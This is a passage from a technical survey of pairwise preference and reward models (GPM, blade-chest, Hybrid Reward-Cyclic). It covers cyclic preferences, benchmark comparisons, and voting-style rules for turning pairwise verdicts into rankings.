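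Rescaling two-dimensional vectors to length 1 changes which preferences they can represent, because each response keeps only its angle. Only differences between angles matter, so n responses have n − 1 free parameters, as many as under Bradley-Terry. The two models nearly agree for responses close together on the circle. For example, with responses at 0, 10 and 20 degrees and τ = 0.1, the log-odds are 1.74 between neighbours and 3.42 between the outer two, compared with 3.47 for the outer two under Bradley-Terry given the same log-odds between neighbours.

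Mild cycles are a bigger problem. In the earlier example, each response beat the next with probability 0.7. This requires three equal scores around the circle, but only a spacing of 120 degrees produces them, and that spacing gives a probability of 0.9998. Adding a second plane in which all the vectors point in the same direction removes this limitation. The second plane adds nothing to any score, but it takes up part of each vector's length, so their components in the first plane can be shorter, which allows weaker cycles. The same method restores exact Bradley-Terry scores, as long as the log-odds stay within the model's range.

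### What a fixed number of dimensions can represent

The formula resembles that of the blade-chest model, which Chen and Joachims proposed for games in 2016. That model gives each player two vectors, a "blade" and a "chest". *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) explains that a player has an advantage when its blade is close to the opponent's chest and its own chest is far from the opponent's blade. The model can represent rock-paper-scissors by placing Rock's blade at Scissors' chest, Scissors' blade at Paper's chest, and Paper's blade at Rock's chest.

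One version of the blade-chest model uses inner products instead of distances. Its formula adds a difference in ordinary ratings but is otherwise the same as GPM's, with the first entries of GPM's planes as one vector and the second entries as the other. GPM differs mainly in using a language model to compute the vectors from text, so it can compare responses that never appeared in training, while the blade-chest model has to learn each player's vectors from that player's games.

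*Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) remarked that very little was known about how many dimensions blade-chest models need. For GPM, Zhang and colleagues prove that 2n dimensions are enough to reproduce any antisymmetric table of scores among n responses, again with vectors of any length. The proof gives each response a plane of its own:

- The first entry of response i's vector is 1 in its own plane and 0 in all the others.
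- The second entry in the plane of response l is half the score of l against i.

When we compare i with j, only their two planes contribute. The plane of i contributes half of s(i, j), and the plane of j contributes minus half of s(j, i), which is the other half of s(i, j). In the cycle with probabilities of 0.7, where each score is 0.85, A's vector would be (1, 0) in its own plane, (0, −0.42) in B's plane and (0, 0.42) in C's.

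A second proof in the same paper needs only n dimensions when n is even. Both proofs start from a finished table of scores, and the first puts A's result against every rival directly into A's vector. They show that suitable vectors exist, but not that a network can compute A's vector before it has seen the rivals.

Developers also choose the number of dimensions before training and use the same number for every prompt, however many responses there are. A GPM with 2k dimensions can produce only tables of rank 2k or less, so every row is a weighted sum of the same 2k rows. Bradley-Terry tables have rank 2 at most. The table below gives the number of free parameters for vectors of any length, leaving out changes to the vectors that don't affect the scores.

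| Model | Free numbers, 10 responses | Free numbers, 100 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 9 | 99 |
| GPM, 2 dimensions | 17 | 197 |
| GPM, 4 dimensions | 30 | 390 |
| GPM, 8 dimensions | 44 | 764 |
| Any antisymmetric table | 45 | 4,950 |

Eight dimensions are nearly enough for ten responses, but they cannot represent most preference tables for 100 responses. This may matter little if real preferences depend on only a few aspects of quality.

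Fewer dimensions can be enough if only the winner of each pair matters. In *A Theory of Tournament Representations*, Rajkumar, Veerathu and Mir (2021) worked out exactly which patterns of wins two dimensions can produce. For every response, there must be no cycle among the responses it beats and no cycle among the responses that beat it. Among four responses, 48 of the 64 possible patterns meet this condition. In the other 16, three responses form a cycle and the fourth beats all of them or loses to all of them. Rajkumar and colleagues also prove that some patterns among n responses need on the order of √n dimensions, so no fixed number is enough for every set of responses.

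### The cost of comparing every pair

Zhang and colleagues describe GPM's computation as linear in the number of candidates, because the network runs once per candidate. The number of pairs still grows quadratically, but each pair takes very little arithmetic. With eight-dimensional vectors, scoring a pair takes 12 multiplications, so scoring all 4,950 pairs among 100 candidates takes about 60,000. By comparison, the released Gemma version of GPM has 2.5 billion parameters, so it needs roughly 2 billion multiplications to process a single token.

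Counting runs understates GPM's advantage over joint models, because a joint model also reads a longer text in each run. Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens and each of ten responses has 300. GPM reads 10 texts of 500 tokens, or 5,000 tokens. A joint model reads 45 texts of 800 tokens, which is 36,000 tokens, or 72,000 if it judges each pair in both orders.

Developers can also store the vectors, so comparing an eleventh candidate with ten existing ones takes one more run of GPM, while a joint model needs ten. Processing each response separately also allows longer responses. Zhang and colleagues cut off inputs at 2,048 tokens for the prompt and one response, while PairRM fits the prompt and both responses into the same number of tokens.

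GPM has no speed advantage over a scalar reward model, so the case for preferring it to one depends on its accuracy.

### Accuracy on RewardBench

Zhang and colleagues trained scalar reward models and GPMs on about 80,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection and tested them on RewardBench. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) later trained both kinds of model on a version of the same collection. The table shows average accuracy for the scalar model and the best GPM in each set of experiments.

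| Base model | Experiment | Scalar model | Best GPM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Zhang and colleagues | 74.85% | 82.29% (6 dimensions) | 7.44 |
| Gemma-2B | Huang and colleagues | 79.76% | 80.99% (2 dimensions) | 1.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Zhang and colleagues | 90.56% | 91.90% (8 dimensions) | 1.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Huang and colleagues | 90.46% | 91.14% (2 dimensions) | 0.68 |

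When Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with Gemma-2B, the GPM's gain over the scalar model shrank from more than seven points to about one, mainly because the scalar model did better. The scalar model's score on RewardBench's chat category rose from 67.32% to 81.56%, while the two-dimensional GPM's overall average barely changed, from 80.33% to 80.99%. Most of the original gain therefore seems to have come from a weak scalar baseline.

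One possible reason is the constant τ. Zhang and colleagues list it only for GPM, whereas Huang and colleagues also divided the scalar model's reward differences by 0.1. Dividing by 0.1 makes the log-odds change ten times as much for the same change in the network's output, which could help a model trained for only two passes through the data. Neither group tested a scalar model with and without this scaling.

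The smaller gains are hard to distinguish from chance. In both experiments, the best GPM was chosen by its score on the benchmark itself, from four sizes in the first and two in the second, which slightly favours GPM. Zhang and colleagues also trained models with and without the layer that weights the planes. In two dimensions this layer should make no difference, because the released code always gives a single plane a weight of 1, but the average scores still differed by 0.06 to 0.82 points. If these experiments used the released code, differences of that size can arise from training the same model twice. The gain with Llama-3.1-8B was 1.34 points in one experiment and 0.68 in the other. However, GPM scored higher with both base models in both experiments, which is some evidence of a small real advantage.

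The best number of dimensions was six for Gemma-2B and eight for Llama-3.1-8B, but Llama's scores with four, six and eight dimensions were all within 0.3 points of each other. Umer and colleagues used six because they found no benefit from adding more on the Skywork data, and suggest that the best number depends on the dataset.

Fixing the vectors' length at 1 had mixed effects. In models with the weighting layer, it improved Llama's average at all four sizes, by 0.6 to 1.6 points. With Gemma-2B, it lowered the average at three of the four sizes, although Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. They suggest that a small network may benefit from the freedom to vary the vectors' lengths.

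RewardBench consists of separate pairs, so it can't show that the advantage, whatever its size, comes from representing cycles. The advantage may instead arise because a vector is easier to train than a single number.

### Accuracy on constructed cycles

To test cycles directly, Zhang and colleagues built four small datasets from UltraFeedback, which rates each response on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. A response's ratings can differ a lot. For example, one answer about the Mississippi Arts Center got 5 for honesty because it was confident and detailed, but only 2 for instruction following because it mixed in facts about other institutions.

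Such differences make it possible to build a cycle by judging each pair on a different criterion. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B might beat C on truthfulness, and C might beat A on helpfulness. The data given to the models showed which response won but not which criterion was used. Each dataset used three of the four criteria and contained between 216 and 363 examples.

Zhang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on each dataset for 50 passes. GPM correctly predicted 100% of the verdicts in all four datasets, while the scalar model correctly predicted 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%.

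A scalar model ranks the responses, and any ranking gets at most two of the three verdicts in a cycle right, so the model's accuracy over complete cycles cannot exceed 67%. A random ranking is equally likely to get one or two verdicts right, so it averages 50%. Zhang and colleagues compare the scalar model to random guessing, but on three of the datasets its accuracy was much closer to 67% than to 50%.

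The experiment confirms that a trained network can find the vectors that should exist in theory. It provides little evidence about whether GPM can predict cycles in new data. The test pairs differed from the training pairs but came from the same dataset, and a network with 2 billion parameters can memorise a great deal in 50 passes through a few hundred examples. The cycles are also artificial, since no judge produced these verdicts by comparing the responses as a whole.

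### What is lost when responses are read separately

GPM can represent the same cycles as a joint pairwise model, but it can't compare the two texts directly because it embeds each response separately. For the two history answers that differ only in the year, 1648 or 1684, it computes each vector without seeing the other answer, so it can't use the fact that only the year matters in this comparison. If the network has learned the right year, it can still separate the two answers, as can a scalar model. If it hasn't, the vectors will probably be nearly the same, and the score will be close to zero.

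Embedding each response separately may be a greater disadvantage for long solutions to mathematics problems. When two solutions agree up to the fifth step, a joint model can focus on where they diverge. GPM must check every step of each solution without access to the other and summarise the result in perhaps eight numbers. Adding dimensions lets the summary hold more detail, but the network still has no information about which step to check most carefully.

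The published experiments don't show how much accuracy is lost by embedding the responses separately, because neither Zhang and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues compared GPM with a joint model. There is a hint in the reasoning category of RewardBench, where Dong and colleagues' joint model scored about eight points higher than their scalar model, with LLaMA-3-8B as the base. When Zhang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, GPM scored slightly below the scalar model on reasoning at every embedding size. This would make sense if the joint model's gain came from reading the two solutions side by side. But Zhang and colleagues' scalar model already scored 96.47%, which left little room for improvement, and with the smaller Gemma-2B, GPM beat the scalar model on reasoning by 1.8 to 5.6 points.

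## Separating an overall ranking from the cyclic part

Preferences can combine a clear ranking with a cycle. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with the board game Stratego, where higher-ranked pieces defeat lower-ranked ones, so a marshal defeats a miner. But a miner can defuse a mine, and a mine destroys a marshal. GPM has to fit both patterns into one vector per response. Huang and colleagues used a result from game theory to build a model with a separate output for each pattern.

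### Splitting a table of scores

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) splits any antisymmetric table of log-odds scores into two parts. Each response gets a rating equal to the average of its row, including the zero against itself. The differences between ratings make up the transitive part. Subtracting them from the table leaves the cyclic part, whose rows each sum to zero.

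Suppose A beats B with a score of 1.8, B beats C with 1.2, and C beats A with 0.3. These scores correspond to win probabilities of 0.86, 0.77 and 0.57. A's rating is its average score against A, B and C, which is (0 + 1.8 − 0.3)/3, or 0.5. Each cell below shows a score as a rating difference plus a remainder.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.8 = 0.7 + 1.1 | −0.3 = 0.8 − 1.1 | 0.5 |
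| B | −1.8 = −0.7 − 1.1 | 0 | 1.2 = 0.1 + 1.1 | −0.2 |
| C | 0.3 = −0.8 + 1.1 | −1.2 = −0.1 − 1.1 | 0 | −0.3 |

The ratings rank the responses A, B, C, and the remainder is a cycle of 1.1 on each pair. With three responses, the remainder on each pair is always a third of the sum around the triangle, and here that sum is 3.3.

The method works because the ratings add up to zero. Every score appears twice in the table with opposite signs, so the scores cancel. The average difference between A's rating and all the ratings, including its own, is therefore A's rating. Subtracting these differences from the table removes exactly the average of each row.

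The two parts are also orthogonal, meaning that the products of their matching entries sum to zero. Their sums of squares therefore add up to that of the original scores. Over the three pairs, the transitive part contributes 1.14 and the cyclic part 3.63, or 76% of the total. According to *The Network HHD* (2020), the transitive part is the table of rating differences closest to the original. Bradley-Terry training usually gives slightly different ratings because it matches average win probabilities instead of average log-odds.

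The cyclic part can be large even when there is no cycle. In the earlier example from Bertrand and colleagues, A beats both B and C with probability 0.55, and B beats C with probability 0.95. The remainder is 0.98 per pair, although the majorities agree on the order A, B, C. Three responses form a cycle only if the remainder is larger than every rating gap it has to overturn. In the table above, A's rating is 0.8 higher than C's, and the remainder of 1.1 overturns that lead. If the lead were 1.2 and the remainder were still 1.1, A would beat C and there would be no cycle.

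Like Bradley-Terry rewards, the ratings depend on which responses are in the table. If the table above contained three copies of C, the ratings would be 0.18 for A, 0.36 for B and −0.18 for C, so B would overtake A without any change in the verdicts. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to infinite sets of players, where a rating is the average score against a chosen probability distribution over players.

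In their 2018 paper, Balduzzi and colleagues also used the split to predict games between eight Go programs. They gave each program a rating and a two-dimensional vector, and predicted each game from the difference in ratings plus a GPM-style score computed from the vectors. They required the vectors to average zero across the programs, which keeps the ranking out of them. Three of the programs formed a cycle. An AlphaGo version with a value network beat one with a policy network 70% of the time, the policy version beat a program called Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. Ratings alone predicted the wrong winner for two of these three pairs, but adding the vectors gave the right winner for all three.

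### When one response beats a whole cycle

Suppose A, B and C form a cycle and a fourth response, D, beats all three. A scalar reward model can rank D first but can't represent the cycle. If a two-dimensional GPM represents the cycle, it can't also represent D beating all three.

Everything D beats must lie in the half-circle that runs counterclockwise from D. Within that half-circle, each response beats every response further counterclockwise, so A, B and C are strictly ordered by angle and can't form a cycle. This holds even if the vectors vary in length, because length changes the size of a score but not its sign.

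Bertrand and colleagues prove a more general version. Apart from borderline cases, a two-dimensional table either has no cycles or has a cycle that runs through every response. Such a cycle exists when the origin lies inside the polygon around the vectors. No cycle can run through D, because no other response beats it.

A second plane solves the problem. A, B and C are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees in the first plane and share the same vector in the second. D has no component in the first plane and is 90 degrees clockwise from the others in the second. The first plane determines the cycle, and the second determines D's wins. This also works with unit-length vectors. With a weight of one half on each plane and τ = 0.1, each member of the cycle beats the next with probability 0.90, and D beats each of them with probability 0.97.

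Huang and colleagues prove that GPM can represent a cycle together with a response that beats all its members if and only if the model has more than two dimensions. They also prove that, for any fixed number of dimensions, there is a cycle for which no such response exists. Their proof spreads the members of the cycle evenly around a circle, repeats each member's vector in every plane, and shows that no other vector beats them all.

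That argument fixes the members' vectors in advance. If the vectors can have any length, the same scores among the members also fit into a single plane, which leaves the other dimensions free for D. The example therefore doesn't prove the second half for more than two dimensions. However, if the members' scores need every available dimension and each member's scores against the others add up to zero, a new response's scores against them must also add up to zero, so it can't beat them all. Five responses are enough to meet these conditions in four dimensions. This limit applies to exact scores. If only the winners matter, a GPM with four dimensions can represent a cycle of any length and a response that beats every member of it.

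### The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model

The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) adds a difference in rewards to a GPM score:

s(i, j) = r_i − r_j + GPM score of v_i against v_j

The language model runs once per response, and two small layers take its final internal vector as input, so comparing many candidates takes about as much computation as with GPM. One layer outputs the reward r, which HRC clips to a fixed range from −δ to δ. The other outputs the vector v. As in GPM, v has length 1 and the prompt determines the weights of the planes.

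HRC can handle D by giving it a high reward. If the plane weights add up to 1, as they do in the released GPM code, a reward lead of more than 1 guarantees a win, however complicated the cycle is. This works only if the clipping range allows a lead that large.

An HRC with a reward and a two-dimensional vector is a special case of a four-dimensional GPM whose vectors can have any length, because a plane with entries (r, 1) reproduces a difference in rewards. HRC is therefore no more expressive than that GPM, and any advantage over it must come from easier learning. Huang and colleagues describe the reward as a shortcut for learning about dominant responses.

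They tested this on cycles built from UltraFeedback's ratings, as Zhang and colleagues did, but added a fourth response that was better than the other three on all the criteria used. Accuracy first rose from 50% to about 75% as the models learned to recognise the dominant response, which settles three of the six pairs and leaves the rest to chance. It then rose towards 100% as the models learned the cycle.

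HRC finished the first stage sooner than a four-dimensional GPM and ended with higher accuracy. The two-dimensional GPM never learned the cycle, as expected from the half-circle argument. Four dimensions can represent this pattern, so HRC's advantage over the larger GPM supports the shortcut explanation. However, Huang and colleagues designed the data to have exactly the structure that HRC assumes.

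### Results on RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, a model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. The sixth, Ties, has 102 questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and the model must score every correct answer above every wrong one. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

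Huang and colleagues tested all three kinds of model after training them on the Skywork pairs.

| Model | Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93 | 70.10 |
| GPM, 2 dimensions | 55.32 | 70.08 |
| GPM, 4 dimensions | 56.40 | 69.69 |
| HRC, reward and 2 dimensions | 57.63 | 70.95 |
| HRC, reward and 4 dimensions | 57.12 | 70.67 |

GPM scores almost the same as Bradley-Terry here, slightly higher in one of the four comparisons and slightly lower in the other three. The best HRC leads the best other model by 1.23 points with Gemma and 0.85 with Llama. On the original RewardBench, the best HRC led the best GPM by 1.21 and 0.85 points.

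These leads are small for a benchmark of this size. The limited number of questions alone gives each average a standard error of roughly 1.2 to 1.3 points, although comparing models on the same questions is more precise than that. The gains also varied by domain. With Llama, the smaller HRC beat Bradley-Terry by about 4 points on both factuality and Focus, which tests whether answers stay on topic, but lost by more than 4 points on mathematics.

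Huang and colleagues cite the Ties results as evidence that HRC handles complex preferences well. But the smaller HRC model leads the other models there by one to three questions out of 102. The reported scores all correspond to whole numbers of questions, so they seem to omit the part of the official scoring that checks whether the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones.

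Three of the 12 models with one HRC component removed scored higher than the full version. The best Llama score, 71.25, came from a model with the larger vector and no unit-length rule. With the same vector size, replacing the prompt-dependent weights with one learned constant raised the score from 70.67 to 71.04. Removing clipping raised Gemma's score with the larger vector by 0.12. The individual components therefore have no consistent effect, and differences of about half a point probably mean little.

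Still, the ablations suggest that HRC has a small real advantage. Of the 16 HRC models, including full and reduced versions, 15 beat every Bradley-Terry and GPM model with the same base model. The advantage seems to come from adding a scalar to a vector score, since it mostly remains when any other component is removed.

### Cycles, or a better output layer?

Like the original RewardBench, this benchmark only tests whether right answers beat wrong ones. A scalar model could get every question right, so the benchmark can't show that a model improves by representing cycles.

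The four-dimensional GPM can also represent cycles, yet it gains almost nothing over Bradley-Terry on this benchmark. If cyclic structure were the main source of HRC's advantage, GPM should have gained at least part of it. The advantage more likely comes from a better-shaped output layer, in which the scalar learns overall quality directly and the vector gives the network another way to fit what remains.

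The learned vectors don't separate cycles from the ranking either. The vector part is purely cyclic only if the vectors average zero, because then its average score for every response is zero. For the smaller HRC with Gemma, the average was about (0.13, −0.51), although Huang and colleagues expected unit-length vectors to spread evenly in all directions. The length of this average is 0.53, on a scale from 0 (the vectors cancel out) to 1 (they all point the same way). The vector part can therefore raise or lower a response's rating by up to 0.53, compared with a maximum score of 1 for any single comparison in a plane with weight 1. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors may carry some of the ranking.

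For a given set of candidates, a developer can correct this after training without changing any prediction. The developer subtracts the candidates' average vector from each candidate's vector, then adds to each candidate's reward the score its original vector gets against that average. The new vectors average zero, so the reward and vector parts match the decomposition exactly. The correction matters if a developer uses the two parts separately, as Huang and colleagues do in a training method that gives the reward more weight in early rounds.

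Running the benchmark with HRC's reward alone would be the most direct check. If the reward alone did as well as the full model, the vector part would have helped during training but added nothing to the verdicts. Huang and colleagues don't report this test, and they don't compare HRC with a model that has an equally large output layer but can't represent cycles.

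## Turning pairwise verdicts into a ranking

A pairwise model scores each pair of candidates, so picking the best of N responses also requires a rule for combining the scores. A joint pairwise model, GPM or HRC can score every pair, and the same rules apply to all three.

### Rules for combining the scores

The simplest rule gives a candidate one point for each rival it beats and half a point for each tie. The Copeland score subtracts losses from wins, which gives the same order. *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) ranks texts this way from a language model's verdicts. Without errors or ties, the Copeland scores of N candidates should run N − 1, N − 3 and so on down to −(N − 1), so the distance from that sequence helps to estimate the judge's error rate. A cycle also disturbs the sequence, so this estimate counts every cycle as an error.

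A second rule adds up each candidate's log-odds scores against all its rivals, so a big win counts for more than a narrow one. This sum is N times the row average used as a rating in the previous section, so it ignores the cyclic part of the table.

The Borda count was originally an election rule. Each voter ranks all the candidates and gives each one a point for every candidate ranked below it. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) applies it to language models by treating each test question as a voter that ranks the models by how often they solved it. A candidate's average points per voter equal the sum of its probabilities of beating each rival. With a table of preference probabilities, one can therefore rank candidates by their mean win probability, without individual voters' rankings.

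One can also fit a Bradley-Terry reward to each candidate and rank by reward. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a soft fit, which uses the preference probabilities, from a hard fit, which uses only the winner of each pair. Bradley-Terry ranks items by average win rate when all pairs count equally, so the soft fit to a full table gives the same order as mean win probability, and the hard fit gives the same order as counting wins. A Bradley-Terry fit is more useful when some pairs are missing, because it accounts for how strong each candidate's opponents were.

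LLM-Blender calls its versions of the first two rules MaxWins and MaxLogits, and PairRanker uses MaxLogits by default. Jiang and colleagues run the ranker on both orders of every pair. If M(A, X) is A's lead over X when A comes first in the input, then

MaxLogits(A) = sum over rivals X of ( M(A, X) − M(X, A) )

The second term is X's lead when X comes first. Each difference is twice the position-corrected preference, so position bias cancels. In the earlier example with scores of 1.4 and 0.2, A gains 1.2 from the pair and B loses 1.2. MaxWins also uses both runs but awards a point for each win, so A and B get one point each. Such split verdicts seem uncommon, since Jiang and colleagues report that PairRanker's verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time when the two candidates swapped places.

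### A table on which the rules disagree

Suppose A, B and C form a cycle and all three beat D. Each score below is the log-odds that the row's candidate beats the column's. The last column gives the soft Bradley-Terry fit, with D's reward set to zero.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Wins | Sum of log-odds | Mean win probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
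| A | – | 2.0 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 2 | 2.6 | 0.67 | 1.68 |
| B | −2.0 | – | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2 | −0.6 | 0.48 | 1.04 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.4 | – | 3.0 | 2 | 3.0 | 0.65 | 1.61 |
| D | −1.0 | −1.0 | −3.0 | – | 0 | −5.0 | 0.20 | 0 |

Counting wins leaves A, B and C tied. The sum of log-odds puts C first, while mean win probability and the soft fit put A first. A hard fit would give A, B and C equal rewards and push D's towards minus infinity, because D never wins.

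C leads in log-odds because its large win over D adds 3.0 to its total, while A's win over D adds only 1.0. As probabilities, the two wins are 0.95 and 0.73, so the difference matters much less. Because log-odds have no upper limit, one overconfident score can decide the ranking.

A different weakness of mean win probability is that it depends on the scale of the scores. If every score in the table were halved, C would lead A by 0.606 to 0.601, although no verdict would change. For very small scores, σ is almost linear, so mean win probability ranks candidates as the sum of log-odds does. For very large scores, every probability is close to 0 or 1, so averaging them amounts to counting wins. PairRanker's score difference is about twice the log-odds, so applying σ without first halving the difference moves the ranking closer to a count of wins.

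### How a losing candidate can change the winner

D loses to every other candidate, but it still affects which one wins. Without D, the sums of log-odds are 1.6 for A, 0 for C and −1.6 for B, so A comes first instead of C. If we rank by mean win probability, adding a second copy of D puts C first instead of A, by 0.73 to 0.69. Duplicates can also change a ranking by win counts. With a second copy of B in the original table, A would have 3 wins, B and its copy 2.5 each, and C 2.

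This can easily happen in best-of-N selection, because a language model often writes several similar responses to the same prompt. A candidate may win because it does especially well against a common kind of bad answer.

Any rule that always names one winner and follows the pairwise verdict when only two candidates remain will sometimes change its winner when a losing candidate is removed. Suppose the verdicts form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the rule picks A, removing B makes C the winner. If it picks B, removing C makes A the winner, and if it picks C, removing A makes B the winner. One alternative is to choose among the members of the cycle at random, as a Nash equilibrium policy does.

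### Condorcet winners and the Smith set

A Condorcet winner is a candidate that beats every other candidate in direct comparison. The table above has none, because each member of the cycle loses to another. The Smith set is the smallest group in which every member beats every candidate outside the group. Here it is A, B and C. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member of the Smith set.

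Counting wins always selects from the Smith set. Members of the set beat every outsider, while an outsider can at most beat all the other outsiders, so every member has more wins than any outsider. Ranking by mean win probability or by the sum of log-odds can select a response outside the set. In the earlier example where A narrowly beats both rivals and B easily beats C, A is the Condorcet winner, but B has the higher mean win probability and the higher sum of log-odds (2.74 against 0.40). A Condorcet winner can't come last under either rule, though, because its average result is better than even.

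*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* describes three more rules, all of which select the Condorcet winner if there is one:

- Minimax picks the candidate whose worst defeat is the mildest.
- Ranked Pairs accepts the verdicts from strongest to weakest and skips any that would complete a cycle.
- Kemeny-Young looks for the ordering that agrees best with the pairwise preferences.

On the four-candidate table, all three rule out B, whose loss to A is the strongest verdict in the cycle. They don't settle whether A or C wins, because the other two verdicts in the cycle are equally strong.

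All these rules agree when the table satisfies strong stochastic transitivity and has no ties. If A beats B in such a table, A also does at least as well as B against every other candidate, so A ranks ahead of B whether we add up wins, probabilities or log-odds. An exact Bradley-Terry table is a special case. If the table has no cycles but violates strong stochastic transitivity, counting wins still gives the order of the pairwise verdicts, but averaging probabilities or log-odds may not.

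### How much the rule matters in practice

Jiang and colleagues write that MaxLogits is much better than MaxWins, but the differences in their appendix are small. The table shows the quality of the candidates each rule selected. CIDEr, like ROUGE, measures overlap with human-written references.

| Task and model that wrote the candidates | Measure | MaxWins | MaxLogits |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, PEGASUS | ROUGE-1 | 47.29 | 47.39 |
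| News summaries, GPT-3 | ROUGE-1 | 40.37 | 40.48 |
| Sentences from given concepts, T5 | BLEU | 15.29 | 15.40 |
| Sentences from given concepts, T5 | CIDEr | 15.91 | 15.86 |
| Sentences from given concepts, GPT-3 | CIDEr | 13.76 | 14.07 |

MaxLogits is ahead in four of the five rows, usually by about 0.1 points. Reranking with MaxLogits raised PEGASUS's ROUGE-1 score from 44.56 to 47.39, so using a ranker at all mattered far more than the choice of rule.

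Different ranking methods also tend to agree on larger sets of items. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) compared win counts, a Bradley-Terry fit and Rank Centrality, which scores items with a random walk that tends to move from losers to winners. On tournaments of 50 items, the three methods were almost equally accurate at every level of comparison quality. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) also reports mostly the same results for Bradley-Terry fits and win ratios. Mathematically, these two methods should agree closely when the table of comparisons is full.

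Qian and colleagues found larger differences. They used eight small open models to judge 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles. When they pooled the judges' verdicts, the rank correlation with human ratings (×100) was 45.15 for mean win probability, 47.34 for the hard fit and 49.40 for the soft fit. They attribute the gains to the consistent overall ranking that a Bradley-Terry model imposes.

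That can't explain the soft fit's lead, because on a full table the soft fit and mean win probability must give the same order if they use the same probabilities. The likely cause is position bias, since Qian and colleagues average the two presentation orders before every Bradley-Terry fit but don't describe doing so for mean win probability.

Their comparison of the hard and soft fits is fairer, because both use the corrected probabilities. The hard fit did better for six of the eight individual judges, but the soft fit did better on the pooled verdicts. Qian and colleagues suggest that a single judge's probabilities are often too inconsistent to help, and that pooling averages out some of the noise. Giving each judge its own scale, so that less consistent judges count for less, raised the pooled correlation to 50.50 without human labels.

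Combining pairwise verdicts can also be less accurate than ignoring them. In *Joint Consistency*, Yao, Gastpar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B compare many language models' solutions to problems from four mathematics contests. They tested three pool sizes per contest, and in all 12 settings, picking the most common answer was more accurate than picking by Copeland scores, a Bradley-Terry fit or Elo ratings. For one contest with the largest pool, the most common answer was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 68.3% for Copeland and 68.0% for Bradley-Terry.

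A likely reason is that the pairwise rules rank the distinct answers and ignore how many models gave each one. Larger pools also contain more wrong answers, any of which might be ranked first. On that contest, the Bradley-Terry fit fell from 83.7% to 68.0% as the pool grew from a tenth of the solutions to half. The pairwise rules did better when few models agreed on the right answer. With solutions from only the 15 weakest models on another contest, Bradley-Terry reached 76.3%, Copeland 69.2%, the most common answer 54.7% and Elo 48.7%. Elo updates its ratings after each comparison, so its result depends on the order of the comparisons. This adds avoidable noise when the whole table is available.

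### A single score from a fixed reference

Some software takes one number per response, as a scalar reward model would provide. A developer can get this number from a pairwise model by comparing every response with the same reference response and using the log-odds as the score. The software package that Jiang and colleagues released with PairRM has a function for this, which uses the longest candidate as the reference by default. Users can instead choose the shortest, first, last or median-length candidate, or supply their own reference. *PEAR*, a pairwise model for judging translations, has a similar mode that compares each translation with a human one or any other fixed text.

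Under the Bradley-Terry model, scoring responses against a single reference loses no information about how they compare. Each score is r(response) − r(reference), so changing the reference shifts all the scores by the same amount. The reference also gives the scores a meaningful zero, which ordinary rewards lack, because a positive score means the response is probably better than the reference.

When the Bradley-Terry model doesn't hold, the ranking can depend on the reference, because the scores come from a single column of the table. In the four-candidate example, any member of the cycle can come first:

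| Reference | Ranking by score against the reference |
|---|---|
| A | C, A, D, B |
| B | A, B, C, D |
| C | B, C, A, D |
| D | C first, A and B tied, D last |

With A as the reference, D ranks above B, although B beats D in direct comparison. With D as the reference, A and B tie, although A beats B by 2.0. The method never uses scores between two non-reference candidates, so with a joint pairwise model it also loses the benefit of processing those candidates side by side.

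Rankings of language models can also change with the choice of reference model, even when the verdicts contain no cycles. Xu and colleagues found no cycles in GPT-4-Turbo's averaged verdicts on 20 language models, but when they used each model in turn as the reference, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. A Bradley-Terry fit to the full table of verdicts agreed better with human votes in Chatbot Arena than AlpacaEval's usual ranking against one reference did. With a correction for length, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena was 96.4% for the Bradley-Terry fit and 95.0% for the AlpacaEval ranking.

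Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, found that the strongest and weakest models made the worst references. They tried 22 language models as the reference on 750 prompts and compared each ranking with the one from the full table. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the Kendall correlation (1 for identical orders) was 0.957 for the best reference, Gemma 3 27B, and 0.818 for the worst, OpenAI's o3. The strongest model, o3, beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, and those wins provide little information about how the others compare.

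The choice of reference mattered about as much as the choice of judge. Across five judges, the gap between the best and worst reference ranged from 0.18 to 0.31 in correlation with human rankings. The gap between the best and worst judge, using full tables, was 0.18.

These results come from averaging coarse verdicts over hundreds of prompts. For candidates on a single prompt, log-odds scores preserve more information than verdicts, since two responses that both lose to a strong reference can lose by different amounts. But if the reference is very good or very bad, the model has to distinguish between extreme probabilities, such as 0.98 and 0.99, where small errors change the log-odds a great deal. A reference of middling quality is therefore probably safer here too.

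PairRM uses the longest candidate as its default reference. That candidate may be of any quality and is the most likely to exceed the model's length limit. The longest candidate can also differ between sets, so the same response can get different scores. Using one fixed reference for each prompt avoids this.

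## Choosing among many candidates with fewer comparisons

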